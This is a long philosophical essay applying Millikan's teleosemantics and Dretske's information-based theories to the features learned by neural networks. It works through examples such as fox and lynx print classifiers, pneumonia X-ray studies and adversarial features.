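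He also notices that Millikan's 2004 book is unclear about whether a sign must raise the probability of what it signifies or merely coincide with it often. If it rains 70% of the time with or without a sign, the sign doesn't help predict rain. Experiments on learning suggest that she should require the probability to rise. Robert Rescorla found that rats formed a strong association when a shock followed 20% of tones and never came otherwise. When shocks were equally likely with and without the tone, the rats learned almost nothing.

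He also criticizes Millikan's 2004 requirement that the correlation must have *actually influenced* sign use. Taken literally, the requirement implies that tracks carried no information about quail until some animal had begun to use them, so the first fox to benefit was relying on a correlation that did not yet count as information. One of Stegmann's referees preferred to read her as requiring a correlation strong enough to be usable. Millikan's later comparison of signs with food supports that reading, since grass could feed a cow before any cow had eaten it.

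### A circle of signs, functions and domains

Borg worries that Millikan's terms depend on one another. In her reading, a linguistic sign is the sign it is because of its function, and it has that function only within a domain, so something other than signs and functions must determine the domain. Her example is the sentence "There is a garage around the corner". To a driver who has run out of petrol, it conveys that the garage is open and sells petrol. In a conversation about a village's amenities, it conveys only that there is a garage. If the domain is English, the hearer works out that the garage is open. If the domain is conversations with stranded drivers, that information may be part of the sentence's conventional meaning. Borg sees nothing to stop us from choosing conversations about reasonably priced unleaded petrol as the domain instead.

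She aims this at language, and she grants that domains seem relatively easy to identify for natural signs. They are easier there because we can establish the reason for a correlation without mentioning the sign's function. Quail tracks persist in the wood because quail inherit their feet and go on living there, regardless of any function the tracks have for foxes. Circularity is much harder to avoid for words, since people keep using a word as they do largely because its use serves speakers and hearers, which is its function.

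Millikan's best reply is probably that a use of a sentence belongs with the earlier uses the speaker copied in learning it, whatever we think it means. People who talk to stranded drivers presumably learned "There is a garage" as ordinary English, not as a special formula for drivers, so the domain is wider than Borg's narrow candidates. But some expressions are halfway to becoming special formulas, and their history won't settle the domain precisely. Millikan accepts that the line is vague. Borg replies that too much vagueness here would endanger the distinction between lying and misleading.

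### Tracking a domain

Tracking a domain means relying on a sign where the reason for its correlation holds, and ignoring it or reading it differently elsewhere. Some animals do this by detecting a boundary, like the fox that changes its response to prints when it crosses a stream. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* attributes this ability to perception, which allows animals to follow what natural signs mean within their limited domains. A network that could detect unfamiliar inputs would have a similar ability.

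An animal often does not need to detect anything, because it already lives where the reason holds. It does not have to stay there all the time. If 99% of the prints a fox follows are in the quail wood and the rest are among the pheasants, about 94% of them will lead it to quail. If the fox knew the boundary perfectly, this would rise to 95%, but the gain may not be worth the effort of learning the boundary.

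Detecting a domain's boundary also depends on living in the right place. The stream is a local sign too, since it marks the edge of the quail wood only while the quail stay on their side of it. A fox could learn another sign that showed when the stream was still a good guide, but that sign would also have a domain. At some point the fox must rely on a sign without checking it, in a place where it happens to work.

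The weakness of this arrangement appears only when a creature moves or its surroundings change. A northern bacterium's magnets work just as well in southern waters, so it still lines up with the magnetic field and swims north. But swimming north there takes it up towards the oxygen.

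## Does natural information decide what a feature represents?

On Millikan's account, the magnets of a northern bacterium moved to southern waters still represent low oxygen as lying to the north, though they no longer carry that information. If natural information decided content, the move would have changed or removed what the magnets represent. For Millikan, content depends instead on what had to be true for the bacterium's ancestors to succeed by following their magnets. She uses natural information to explain how an animal comes to have representations that are true often enough to be worth having.

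### What the watching bees need

A honeybee that has found nectar dances when she gets back to the hive. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, describes the code. The average angle between the waggling part of the dance and the vertical gives the angle to the sun at which the other bees should fly, and the number of waggles gives the distance. If each waggle stood for 50 metres, to pick a convenient figure, the rule would be

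(θ, n) → there is nectar 50n metres away, at angle θ to the sun,

and a dance at 40° with six waggles would represent nectar 300 metres away.

One could propose many other rules, such as one that assigns 80 metres to each waggle. For Millikan, the right rule is the one that explains the past success of the dance's consumers, the bees that watch it. Earlier generations of these bees reached nectar because the dances fitted its position by this rule and the bees flew accordingly. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, explain that Millikan calls a condition "Normal" if a minimal, general explanation of such past successes has to mention it.

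Normal conditions need not be usual ones. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau supposes that vervet monkeys give their eagle call so readily that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. The call would still represent an eagle, because looking up at a cloud never helped a monkey.

Oxygen is a Normal condition too, since a bee can't fly without it, so Millikan has to explain why the dance isn't about oxygen. Ryder and colleagues illustrate her answer with beavers, which slap their tails to warn of danger. When and where they slap varies with when and where the danger is, not with anything to do with oxygen. Similarly, the bee's dance varies with the position of the nectar, but no feature of it varies with the state of the air.

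Natural information plays a role only on the dancing bee's side. She has just been at the flowers, which stay where they are and keep producing nectar for a while, so there is a reason dances correlate with nectar. If someone mows the meadow while she is flying home, her dance is false and carries no information about nectar, but its content is the same. If instead the wind confuses her and she dances the wrong distance, but another patch of flowers happens to lie there, her dance is true by luck. It carries no local natural information, yet the bees that follow it feed just as well.

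Millikan argues against Karen Neander, who holds that sensory systems have the function of producing states that carry natural information. In Millikan's example, someone infers from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. The belief carries no information about Dennett, but whatever uses the belief works as well as it would if the belief carried that information. Millikan concludes that selection favoured mechanisms because they produced true representations, regardless of how they produced them.

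Millikan's argument is more convincing about consumers than about producers. Dances are rarely right by luck, so a hive that relied on luck would starve, and selection must have favoured dancers that got their directions by visiting flowers. But suppose a mutant bee found nectar some other way and danced by the same rule. The bees watching her would do equally well, and it is hard to see why the mutant's dances should mean anything different.

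### Does truth still explain success?

Shea objected in 2007, as Peter Godfrey-Smith had briefly in 1996, that Millikan's theory makes it empty to explain successful action by true belief. In Artiga's example, John believes that there is a beer in the fridge, goes there and gets one. We would normally explain his success by the truth of his belief. But if the belief has that content because acting on such beliefs has succeeded when there was beer in the fridge, the explanation seems to be only that John succeeded because he was in the kind of situation in which such actions succeed. Shea compares this to the joke in Molière about a drug that sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Shea grants that mentioning the true belief rules out luck and other people's help. Beyond that, he thinks, it places John's action under a regularity without explaining the regularity.

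Shea's remedy, infotel-semantics, keeps Millikan's condition and adds another. For R to have the content C, C must be the condition under which the consumer's use of R succeeded. R must also carry correlational information about C, and so make C more probable, and its having carried this information must be part of the evolutionary explanation of why the system exists. Shea defines the correlation without mentioning success, so he thinks that true representation gives a substantive explanation of success.

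Millikan answered by clarifying the general form of explanations that refer to intentional states, a part of her view that she thought the literature had overlooked. She argued that local information explains what feeds simple representational systems, but that we need no reference to natural information to explain successful behaviour by the truth of a representation. For the bees, such an explanation could go like this:

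1. The dance is at 40° and has six waggles.
2. There is nectar 300 metres away, at 40° to the sun.
3. The watching bee's mechanisms turn a dance like this into a flight of 300 metres at 40° to the sun.
4. So the bee arrives at the nectar.

Step 2 makes the dance true. The steps don't include how the dancer found the nectar or whether earlier flights succeeded. Past success explains why bees have the mechanisms in step 3, and information explains why step 2 holds as often as it does. Artiga reports that Millikan agreed with Shea that citing a true representation excludes other causes of success, but denied that the explanation is as thin as Shea suggested. In her 2013 reply to a later essay by Shea, she added that correlational information can't explain how the consumer does its job if representations that are true by accident serve it just as well.

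This seems to answer the charge of circularity. Shea could object that steps 1 to 4 explain the bee's success without using the word "true". But the same objection would apply to his own theory, since he also holds that a representation is true if what it represents is the case.

Artiga defends the standard view differently, arguing that a representation's content depends only on what happened earlier, whereas a drug's dormitive virtue is its disposition to produce the effect we want to explain. He compares content to adaptations such as elephants' tusks, which are adaptations because of what they did for past elephants, even though they now endanger their owners by attracting ivory hunters. Shea had anticipated this reply and objected that defining content in terms of the past makes the explanation no more substantial. Artiga's point about new dances is harder for Shea to answer. A bee may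 perform a dance that no bee has performed before, so calling it true means that a mechanism that produced truths by a certain rule in the past has produced one about a new place, not merely that the dance resembles earlier successes with that same dance.

Artiga also argues that Shea's remedy wouldn't work even if the problem were real. Female *Photinus* fireflies flash to attract males, and predatory *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flash to lure those males and eat them. The flash makes both a mate and a predator more probable, so it carries correlational information about both, although only a mate would make the male's approach succeed. A false representation also carries as much of this information as a true one of the same type, so the information can't explain why one led to success and the other didn't. Artiga adds that a bee dance performed only once, and falsely, would correlate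 with nothing and so have no content on Shea's theory. This last objection is weaker because Shea defines information by chances, and a dance could have a good chance of coinciding with nectar before any bee had performed it.

Replacing Shea's correlational information with Millikan's local natural information would make things worse, because local natural information can't be false. If every representation had to carry local natural information about its content, no representation could be false.

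### Dretske's learning period

Dretske gave information a larger role than Millikan does, but only while a creature is acquiring a concept. He distinguished acquiring a concept from later using it in his 1981 book, and afterwards developed the idea in terms of functions. In the later version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a state represents C if learning or selection recruited it to cause some movement because it indicated C. The state has to indicate C only during the recruitment. If it later occurs without C, it is in error. Dretske imagines people making doorbells out of nuts, so that squirrels begin to ring them. A ring would then no longer indicate a visitor, but an inner state that a householder acquired before the squirrels came could still represent one.

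A trained network looks like a good case for this theory. Fodor complained that nobody can draw a principled line between an animal's learning period and what comes after, but a network's training ends with the last change to its weights. The network that sorts prints into "fox" and "lynx" has a unit that is active when a print shows claw marks. During training the unit is active mostly on fox prints, so training strengthens its influence on the answer "fox". If the unit is active next winter, after training has ended, when no fox has passed, a follower of Dretske can say that it falsely represents a fox.

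The trouble starts with Dretske's demand for a probability of 1. Suppose foxes made 1,000 of the prints in the 2,000 photographs and lynxes made the rest, and that by the end of training the unit is active on 940 of the fox prints and 40 of the lynx prints. Then

P(fox | active) = 940 / 980 ≈ 0.96,

and the unit never indicated a fox in Dretske's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Fodor doubted whether states would meet this requirement often enough even during recruitment. With networks the doubt is well founded, because training works by correcting errors, and a network that made none would have nothing to learn from.

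A weaker notion of indication would remove that difficulty, but not Fodor's best-known objection to the learning period. Applied to the network, it runs as follows:

1. After training, a dog's print makes the unit active.
2. The weights were the same at the end of training, so a dog's print would have made the unit active then too.
3. What a state indicates depends on what would produce it, and not only on what did.
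4. So at the end of training the unit indicated *fox or dog*, not *fox*.
5. So when a dog's print makes the unit active later, there is no error.

Anyone who saved a network's final weights can check step 2 by running the photograph through them, whereas for an animal step 2 is a guess about what would have happened. Dretske can't easily reject step 3, because he used the same idea to deny that a thermometer on one person's wall carries information about another person's room.

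He could say that the absence of dogs was a channel condition in the first forest, but then content would depend on which animals happen to live there. Or he could say that the unit would have developed differently if rangers had photographed dogs' prints during training and labelled them "not fox". That is probably true, but different training would have produced a different unit, and Fodor's question is about the one that was actually trained.

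The objection has less force against Millikan, because she derives content from what accounted for the consumer's actual successes rather than from what would trigger a state. If no dog's print was among the training photographs, no success in training was due to a dog.

Dretske also had to explain why the unit, which responds to a fox through patterns in an image, represents the fox and not one of those patterns. In 1986 he answered that a creature must be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of patterns could replace that thing as the content. Barry Loewer replied that this learning stops at death, when the list becomes complete. A network with fixed weights has already stopped learning while it is still in use, so its list is complete too. Dretske later dropped the requirement as a condition on having content at all, but kept it for content that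 explains behaviour.

### What gradient descent does to a weight

In both Millikan's theory and Dretske's later one, a state has content only if it, or a system it belongs to, has a function. So it matters whether training can give a unit a function. The usual training method is gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the network's error.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the claw unit feeds straight into the output. Let a be its activation, v the weight on its connection to the output, and p the probability that the network gives to "fox". Let y be 1 if the ranger's label is "fox" and 0 if it is "lynx". With a standard measure of error, one step of training on one photograph is

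v ← v + η(y − p)a,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Take η = 0.1, a = 2 and p = 0.6. If the label is "fox", v rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.08. If the label is "lynx", v falls by 0.12. If the unit is inactive, a is 0 and v stays as it was. At the end of training, v is therefore its random starting value plus the sum of these changes. The connection is strong because the unit's activity used to go with the label "fox" when the network was not yet confident enough of that answer.

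Training by gradient descent is not natural selection. Neander's definition of a biological function, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that earlier items of the same type contributed to the fitness of an organism's ancestors, and weights have no ancestors of that kind. Millikan's basic definition requires a thing to be a copy of earlier things and to exist because of what they did. One could regard the unit after each training step as a slightly altered copy of the unit before it, but no rival copies compete, because gradient descent calculates which nearby value would do better without trying it out. Developers sometimes train several networks and keep the best, which is selection among variants, but it acts on whole networks.

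Garson has proposed that differential retention, in which some things persist and others disappear because of what they do, can count as selection even if none of them reproduces. He intends this to include selection among neural structures in the brain. Gradient descent fits his proposal in one respect, since it mostly leaves a connection alone when the network already gives the right answer. If p is 0.99 on a fox print, v rises by only 0.002. But gradient descent also alters connections that don't work well, whereas Garson's kind of selection would only remove them.

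Learning from feedback is a closer match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau allows functions to come from learning, and Dretske allows them to come from conditioning. A rat presses a lever more often if earlier presses brought it food. With a network, the training program instead supplies the right answer and calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. That difference doesn't seem to matter for functions. In both cases, something has its present form because of how its earlier effects compared with some standard, and the formula for v shows exactly how this happens.

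Not everything that persists because of its own effects has a function. Larry Wright's early definition, on which a thing's function is whatever effect explains why it is there, has a counterexample in a man who grips an electrified pole. The current stops him from letting go, so on that definition the function of his grip is to let the current through him. Similarly, a common type of unit in neural networks outputs 0 whenever its inputs add up to a negative number, and such a unit can end up inactive on every photograph. Training then never changes its weights, so its inactivity keeps it inactive. That doesn't make inactivity its function, because a function has to be an effect that helped to reduce the error.

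Gradient descent also changes the weights on the connections *into* the claw unit. If x is one of the unit's inputs and u is the weight on it, then while the unit is active the step is

u ← u + η(y − p)vx.

This contains v, the weight that determines how the output uses the unit. If v is 0, training does not change u. Training therefore shapes what the unit detects only through the rest of the network's use of it. In Millikan's terms, the unit is the producer, and the rest of the network is the consumer that helps to shape it.

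A unit could thus carry plenty of information and have no function. Suppose a second unit correlates well with foxes because of its random starting weights, but other units already bring p close to the right answer. Then y − p is nearly 0, and the second unit's v may also stay near 0. An investigator could tell from the unit's activity when a photograph shows a fox's print, but nothing in the network uses that activity, so on Millikan's view the activity would have no content.

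Millikan also allows derived functions. Ryder and colleagues illustrate them with a chameleon, whose colour-changing mechanism has the function of matching its skin to whatever it sits on. Each pattern the mechanism produces has a derived function of hiding the animal, even if no chameleon has shown that pattern before. A training program that a wildlife service runs to sort prints might give its products derived functions in the same way. This could settle what the whole network is for, but it helps much less in determining the function of a single middle-layer unit that nobody planned.

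### The consumer of a feature

The claw unit's immediate consumer is the later part of the network. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives a parallel from vision, where one mechanism detects edges and another uses its results to represent whole objects. The second mechanism is a consumer even though it only produces more representations. The edge detector represents edges because the second mechanism treats the detector's results in ways appropriate to edges.

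In the fox and lynx network, the only effect of activity in the claw unit is to make the answer "fox" more probable. All 980 photographs on which the unit was active showed claw marks, including the 40 lynx prints on which its activity generally made the error worse. So claw marks don't explain why using the unit helped in some cases and not in others. The presence of a fox does, and on Millikan's approach *fox* is the better candidate for the unit's content.

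Many people will feel that the unit represents claw marks, since that is what it responds to. Paul Pietroski raised the same objection with an imaginary species, the kimu, whose predators, the snorf, hunt them at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu approach red things, so they climb hills to look at the sunrise. This protects them from the snorf, which are bad at climbing hills. A consumer-based theory implies that the kimu's inner state represents the absence of snorf, although it responds to red. Papineau accepts this, provided that the state does nothing else. If the kimu also used it to find apples and avoid blood, redness might well be the condition that all these uses needed.

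The same should hold for networks. Suppose the service trains a larger network to recognise foxes, wolves, badgers and lynxes. Its claw unit raises the probability of fox, wolf and badger and lowers the probability of lynx, while other units respond to the size and spacing of the prints. The claw unit now contributes to several answers, and its uses have in common that they work when there are claw marks. It could have the same incoming weights as the unit in the smaller network and respond to the same images, yet represent *claw marks* while the other unit represents *fox*. The images that activate a unit are therefore not enough to establish its content.

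Even in the smaller network, the unit could represent the ranger's label "fox" rather than the animal. Training compares the network's output with the label, never with the animal. If a ranger wrote "fox" beside three of the clawed lynx prints, activity in the unit reduced the error on those three. Strictly, then, the unit's use succeeded only if the ranger had written "fox".

Millikan might reply that foxes explain both the claw marks and the labels. But Godfrey-Smith has discussed cases like this, in which a state responds to one thing and is useful because of another, and the two have a common cause. Ryder and colleagues report that on Millikan's view, the content is what makes the state useful. She sees no general problem with a state and its content having a common cause, since the same can be true of a belief about the future. On this view, the label is the unit's content, and the fox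 explains why the unit is right so often.

For the feature to represent foxes, it needs a consumer whose success depends on foxes. The warden who decides where to put up fences is one, because a fence against foxes is wasted where there are none, whatever a ranger wrote. If the service tries out several networks and keeps the one that has helped its wardens most, then foxes are part of the reason that network is in use. A network that nobody has used outside training has no such history, though it may have a derived function that comes from the service's purpose in having it built.

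## Can a training distribution serve as a domain?

The claw unit is in the network because of training, but it will be useful next winter only if claw marks still correlate with foxes. An animal can rely on such a correlation while it stays in the sign's domain. If Millikan's account is to cover networks, something must serve as the domain, as the quail wood does in Millikan's example. The obvious candidate is the training distribution, P(x, y), because machine-learning researchers expect a network to work on inputs that follow that distribution but don't guarantee that it will work on others.

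*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a kind of artificial selection and derives the function of a set of weights from its role in reducing error. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), many theorists think that a state gets its meaning from the information it carries and from a history of selection or learning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reviews theories like Millikan's alongside Shea's looser one. Whether the training data supply a domain is a separate question. Millikan explains domains using examples of animals and speakers, so any answer for networks applies her view and is not part of it.

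### Four candidates

The training data, here the 2,000 photographs, are a finished set of past cases, so they have the same drawback as the sample of encounters that Millikan proposed in 2013. The warden wants to know about the next print, which isn't in the set. Within the set, the match between photographs and labels does persist for a reason, because the labels stay in the file. A photograph labeled "fox" on the first pass through the data is still labeled "fox" on the hundredth. A network can therefore use what it learned on earlier passes in later ones, but this doesn't help it with a new photograph.

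A training distribution gives the probability of each pair of image and label, but not the reasons for those probabilities. Suppose that foxes make 96% of the clawed prints in the service's photographs because lynxes there almost never extend their claws. A northern service has an identical distribution for a different reason. Its lynxes often leave clawed prints on a frozen lake, but its rangers never walk on the ice. If rangers in both places start to photograph the lakes and rivers, the correlation will break down in the north but may still hold in the other forest. So a distribution does not determine where a correlation will stop holding.

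Statisticians usually add the assumption that all the examples in training and in later use are independent draws from one distribution. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with a dialogue in which a student recalls hearing a Professor Ghahramani call this "the big lie in machine learning". Assuming that the next print comes from the same distribution means assuming that the correlation will persist. It doesn't explain why the correlation persists, which is what Millikan asks.

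Sometimes people make the assumption true by shuffling the data, which Arjovsky and colleagues call "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the people who assembled the collection mixed them so that the training and test sets would contain similar blends of writers. This gives a good reason why the test digits resemble the training digits, but the reason applies only to the digits that were shuffled.

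The *data-generating process* contains the reasons for the correlations in the data. Some of these reasons persist after data collection ends, while others don't. Foxes still leave clawed prints after the rangers stop collecting, but a ranger's habit of writing "fox" whenever he is unsure affects only the prints he labels.

One candidate for the domain is the part of the world that the process sampled. One forest in one winter is at least a region of space and time, as a domain should be. But its edge is where the rangers stopped walking, which has no special importance for most of the correlations inside it. Fox feet are much the same hundreds of miles away, while there may be dogs in the first village.

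None of the four is a domain in Millikan's sense. Correlations in the data-generating process hold for many different reasons, each with its own domain, and the photographs come from a place and time where these domains overlap. So no single boundary marks where all the correlations in the training distribution hold for a reason, and we have to consider each one separately.

Millikan's account can still explain a lot here, because collecting and labelling are as real as the growth of a bird's foot and can sustain correlations in the same way. The gardener who removed every stone without a truffle beneath it made the remaining stones into signs of truffles. Likewise, if foxes use the forest road and lynxes avoid it, and the rangers photograph near the road all winter, gravel in a picture may indicate a fox throughout the collection. Training will strengthen any connection that uses this correlation,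 for the same reason that it strengthened the connection from the claw unit. A network that relies on gravel has therefore learned more than a mere accident, but gravel indicates foxes only in a small domain, and the wardens may use the network outside it.

### What held-out data test

Researchers normally hold back some of their data to test the trained network. Suppose the service trains a network on 1,600 of its photographs, chosen at random, and the network then gets 380 of the other 400 right, or 95%. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points, so the network's accuracy on such photographs is probably between 93% and 97%.

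Testing the network on the other 400 photographs is a good way to detect accidents of sampling. If three foxes in the training photographs happened to step beside a fallen pine cone, the network may learn to take pine cones for a sign of foxes, but nothing would make the coincidence recur in the 400. A correlation that helps on both sets very probably has a cause other than chance, but the test can't show what that cause is. The same rangers took all 2,000 photographs in the same forest and winter, so a correlation that depended on their route would hold in the 400 just as well as one that depended on the animals' feet. The score would also be 95% regardless of how many dogs lived in the next forest.

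In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on data in which images and labels were related only by accident. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, then trained standard networks without changing any settings. One network, with about 1.6 million adjustable weights, learned to give the assigned label for 100% of the training images. It scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. The same network trained with the true labels also reached 100% in training, but scored 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. The networks fitted random labels even when Zhang and colleagues replaced the pictures with pure noise.

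Within the training set, each picture was perfectly correlated with its random label, but the correlation didn't extend to new pictures. By frequency alone, the pictures would count as perfect signs of their labels. Millikan also requires a reason for the correlation, and random labeling provides none, so she correctly excludes them. This requirement also explains why two networks with identical training scores differed so much on the test, since the runs differed only in whether anything connected the pictures with the labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the test error rose steadily with the share randomized.

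A perfect score in training is therefore poor evidence that a network has found a correlation with a reason behind it. The result also makes success on test images harder to understand. These networks memorized accidental correlations easily, so an inability to memorize them can't be why the networks generalize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) presents this as a puzzle about how learning methods that aren't restricted to simple models can still generalize well. Millikan's account doesn't solve that puzzle. A reason in the world for a correlation makes it possible to generalize, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent finds that correlation when so many others would fit the data equally well.

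A network trained on random labels can still learn something that helps with later training. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on fresh images with either real labels or new random ones. The earlier training sometimes helped, and sometimes hurt because the later layers had become too specialized. Where it helped, the network must have picked up regularities in the images themselves. Neighbouring patches of a photograph go together for reasons that still hold when the labels are scrambled.

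### Two hospitals in one pool

A correlation can be unwanted without being accidental. It is accidental if there is no reason for it to continue. Even when there is a reason, somebody may not want the network to rely on the correlation, perhaps because the network will have to work in places where the reason does not hold.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen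 one without it, which is 0.5 for a network that guesses.

A network trained on films from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new films from the same two places. A rule that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai film likelier to show pneumonia than any NIH film reached 0.861. The rule does well because, at those rates, over 90% of the pneumonia films in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. A network could easily have used the same rule. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, it got only 12 of 22,062 NIH films and 2 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films wrong. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, though the network could tell the hospital from most regions of a film alone.

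Zech and colleagues tested only on films they had kept out of training, so this wasn't overfitting in the usual sense. For Mount Sinai and the NIH, they had also put all of a patient's films on the same side of the split, so the network could not score by recognizing a patient. The correlation wasn't an accident either, because two facts about Mount Sinai would have kept producing it in later films. Most of the hospital's films came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that derived labels from Mount Sinai's written reports also counted a film as positive more readily than the labelling at the other two hospitals did.

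The correlation between this sign and pneumonia exists only in a pool of both hospitals' films, as the figure of 48.5% for quail prints existed only in a survey of both woods. Neither hospital alone can therefore be the sign's domain. Every film from Mount Sinai looks like a Mount Sinai film, so within that hospital the look doesn't separate patients with pneumonia from the rest. Consistent with this, the pooled network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone, almost the same as the 0.802 of a network trained only on those films, and it scored 0.733 on NIH films alone.

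A pool can persist for a reason, however. If one company read both hospitals' X-rays every day, knowing which hospital a film came from would help it decide which films to look at first, for as long as it kept both contracts. In the study, though, the researchers had pooled the films for an experiment.

They then drew 10,000 patients from each hospital for the pool, kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

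| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new pooled films | AUC on Indiana films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The researchers' sampling created the correlation in the last row, and no hospital had produced those rates. Because they sampled the test films in the same way, the held-out score rose from 0.739 to 0.899. The Indiana scores have wide margins of error, since only 39 of its films showed pneumonia. With the natural rates, the pooled network scored 0.815 there, which is if anything better than the 0.756 and 0.725 of the networks trained at a single hospital. So pooling may not have made the network worse at an unfamiliar hospital, but it did make the internal score a poor guide to how the network would do at one.

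An unwanted correlation can even hold everywhere. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network trained on films of patients who already have the tube may learn to detect tubes. Because the tube is there to treat the condition, this sign would work in any hospital that treats pneumothorax. But it is useless in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet. The domain of a sign depends on why it correlates with something, not on what anyone wants it for, so Millikan's account cannot separate wanted correlations from unwanted ones without adding a purpose, such as the warden's or the doctor's.

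Staying in one hospital doesn't guarantee staying in one domain either. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) describe a network for recognizing COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set they first trained it for, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which ran until January 2022. The disease, the patients or the scanners could have changed, and some of the drop may have come from how the researchers happened to divide the first set. To test the effect of that division, they divided the set again in 200 different ways.

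### Patterns that people cannot see

The hospital tokens are easy to recognize once somebody points them out, but networks also use patterns that nobody can see. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, calculated to make a network misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) reproduces a famous case in which a network classifies a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers had supposed that such errors came from overfitting to noise in the training data, which would mean that the network was relying on accidental patterns.

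Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the patterns are often predictive of the true class. They consider a function f that assigns a number to each image, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1. With the label y equal to +1 or −1, the function is useful if, on average over the distribution,

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

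A feature is useful but non-robust if an adversary can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label by making only small changes to the images. Ordinary training does not account for robustness, because anything that correlates with the label reduces the error, whether it is a visible tail or an invisible pattern of pixels.

Their main experiment went like this:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and choose another class, say *cat*.
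2. Alter the photograph very slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label it "cat", though to a person it still looks like a dog.
4. Do the same with the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

Nearly all the labels in this training set look wrong to a person. If the perturbations exploited only accidents in the first network's training, the new network should do no better than chance on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that all dogs were relabelled as cats, for instance. Under such a rule, a network that learned from the visible shapes would misclassify ordinary photographs.

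| Labels in training | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| True classes, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New classes chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New classes chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. Gabriel Goh later found that a little of the accuracy with random classes could come from visible features that the perturbations had slightly strengthened. This doesn't explain the results with the fixed rule, where the visible features pointed to the wrong class.

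The patterns recur in test images that no network had seen, so they are not accidents of one training set. Ilyas and colleagues call them part of the data's own geometry, unwelcome only by a human standard of which images are alike. But the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, which leaves open why the patterns recur. They might come from the texture of fur, or from the cameras and file formats that people tend to use for pictures of cats. If they come from fur, their domain is about as wide as that of cats. If they come from cameras or file formats, it ends when people change them. Separately collected photographs, taken with other equipment, would help to decide between these explanations.

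Buckner raises a similar doubt when he asks which of these patterns are real and which are artefacts, like the lens flare in a photograph taken towards the sun. He connects this to Nelson Goodman's riddle about why we may project "green" onto future emeralds but not "grue", which means green before a certain time or blue after it. Buckner points out that an artefact can be useful for prediction, and Millikan's account explains how. A lens produces flare for a reason, so flare is a natural sign of a bright light near the line of sight, though only in pictures taken through such lenses. On her account, we need to know how far the reason for an invisible pattern extends, and we can't learn that by classifying the pattern as real or an artefact.

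Some adversarial perturbations don't use any such pattern. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this, citing perturbations by Preetum Nakkiran that couldn't be used to train a new network to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them adversarial bugs, blind spots of one set of weights. A bug doesn't involve even an accidental correlation in the data. The altered pixels push the network towards "cat" even if they have never appeared with cats in any picture, so there is no sign whose domain we could look for.

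### Comparing environments

Data from several sources may show how far a reason extends, even if held-out data from the same source can't. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a network that learns to recognize cows from photographs in which most of the cows stand on green pasture, and then fails on cows at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows are on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but its strength varies, while the shape of a cow doesn't. Shuffling the two sets together removes this evidence.

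Their condition for a stable correlation is invariance. Let Φ be a feature, Φ(x) its value for an input x, and h a value that occurs in both of two environments, e and e′. Φ is invariant if, for every such h and every pair of environments,

P(y | Φ(x) = h, e) = P(y | Φ(x) = h, e′).

So the distribution of the label given the feature is the same everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues state this for the expected value of the label, which is equivalent when the label is 0 or 1.

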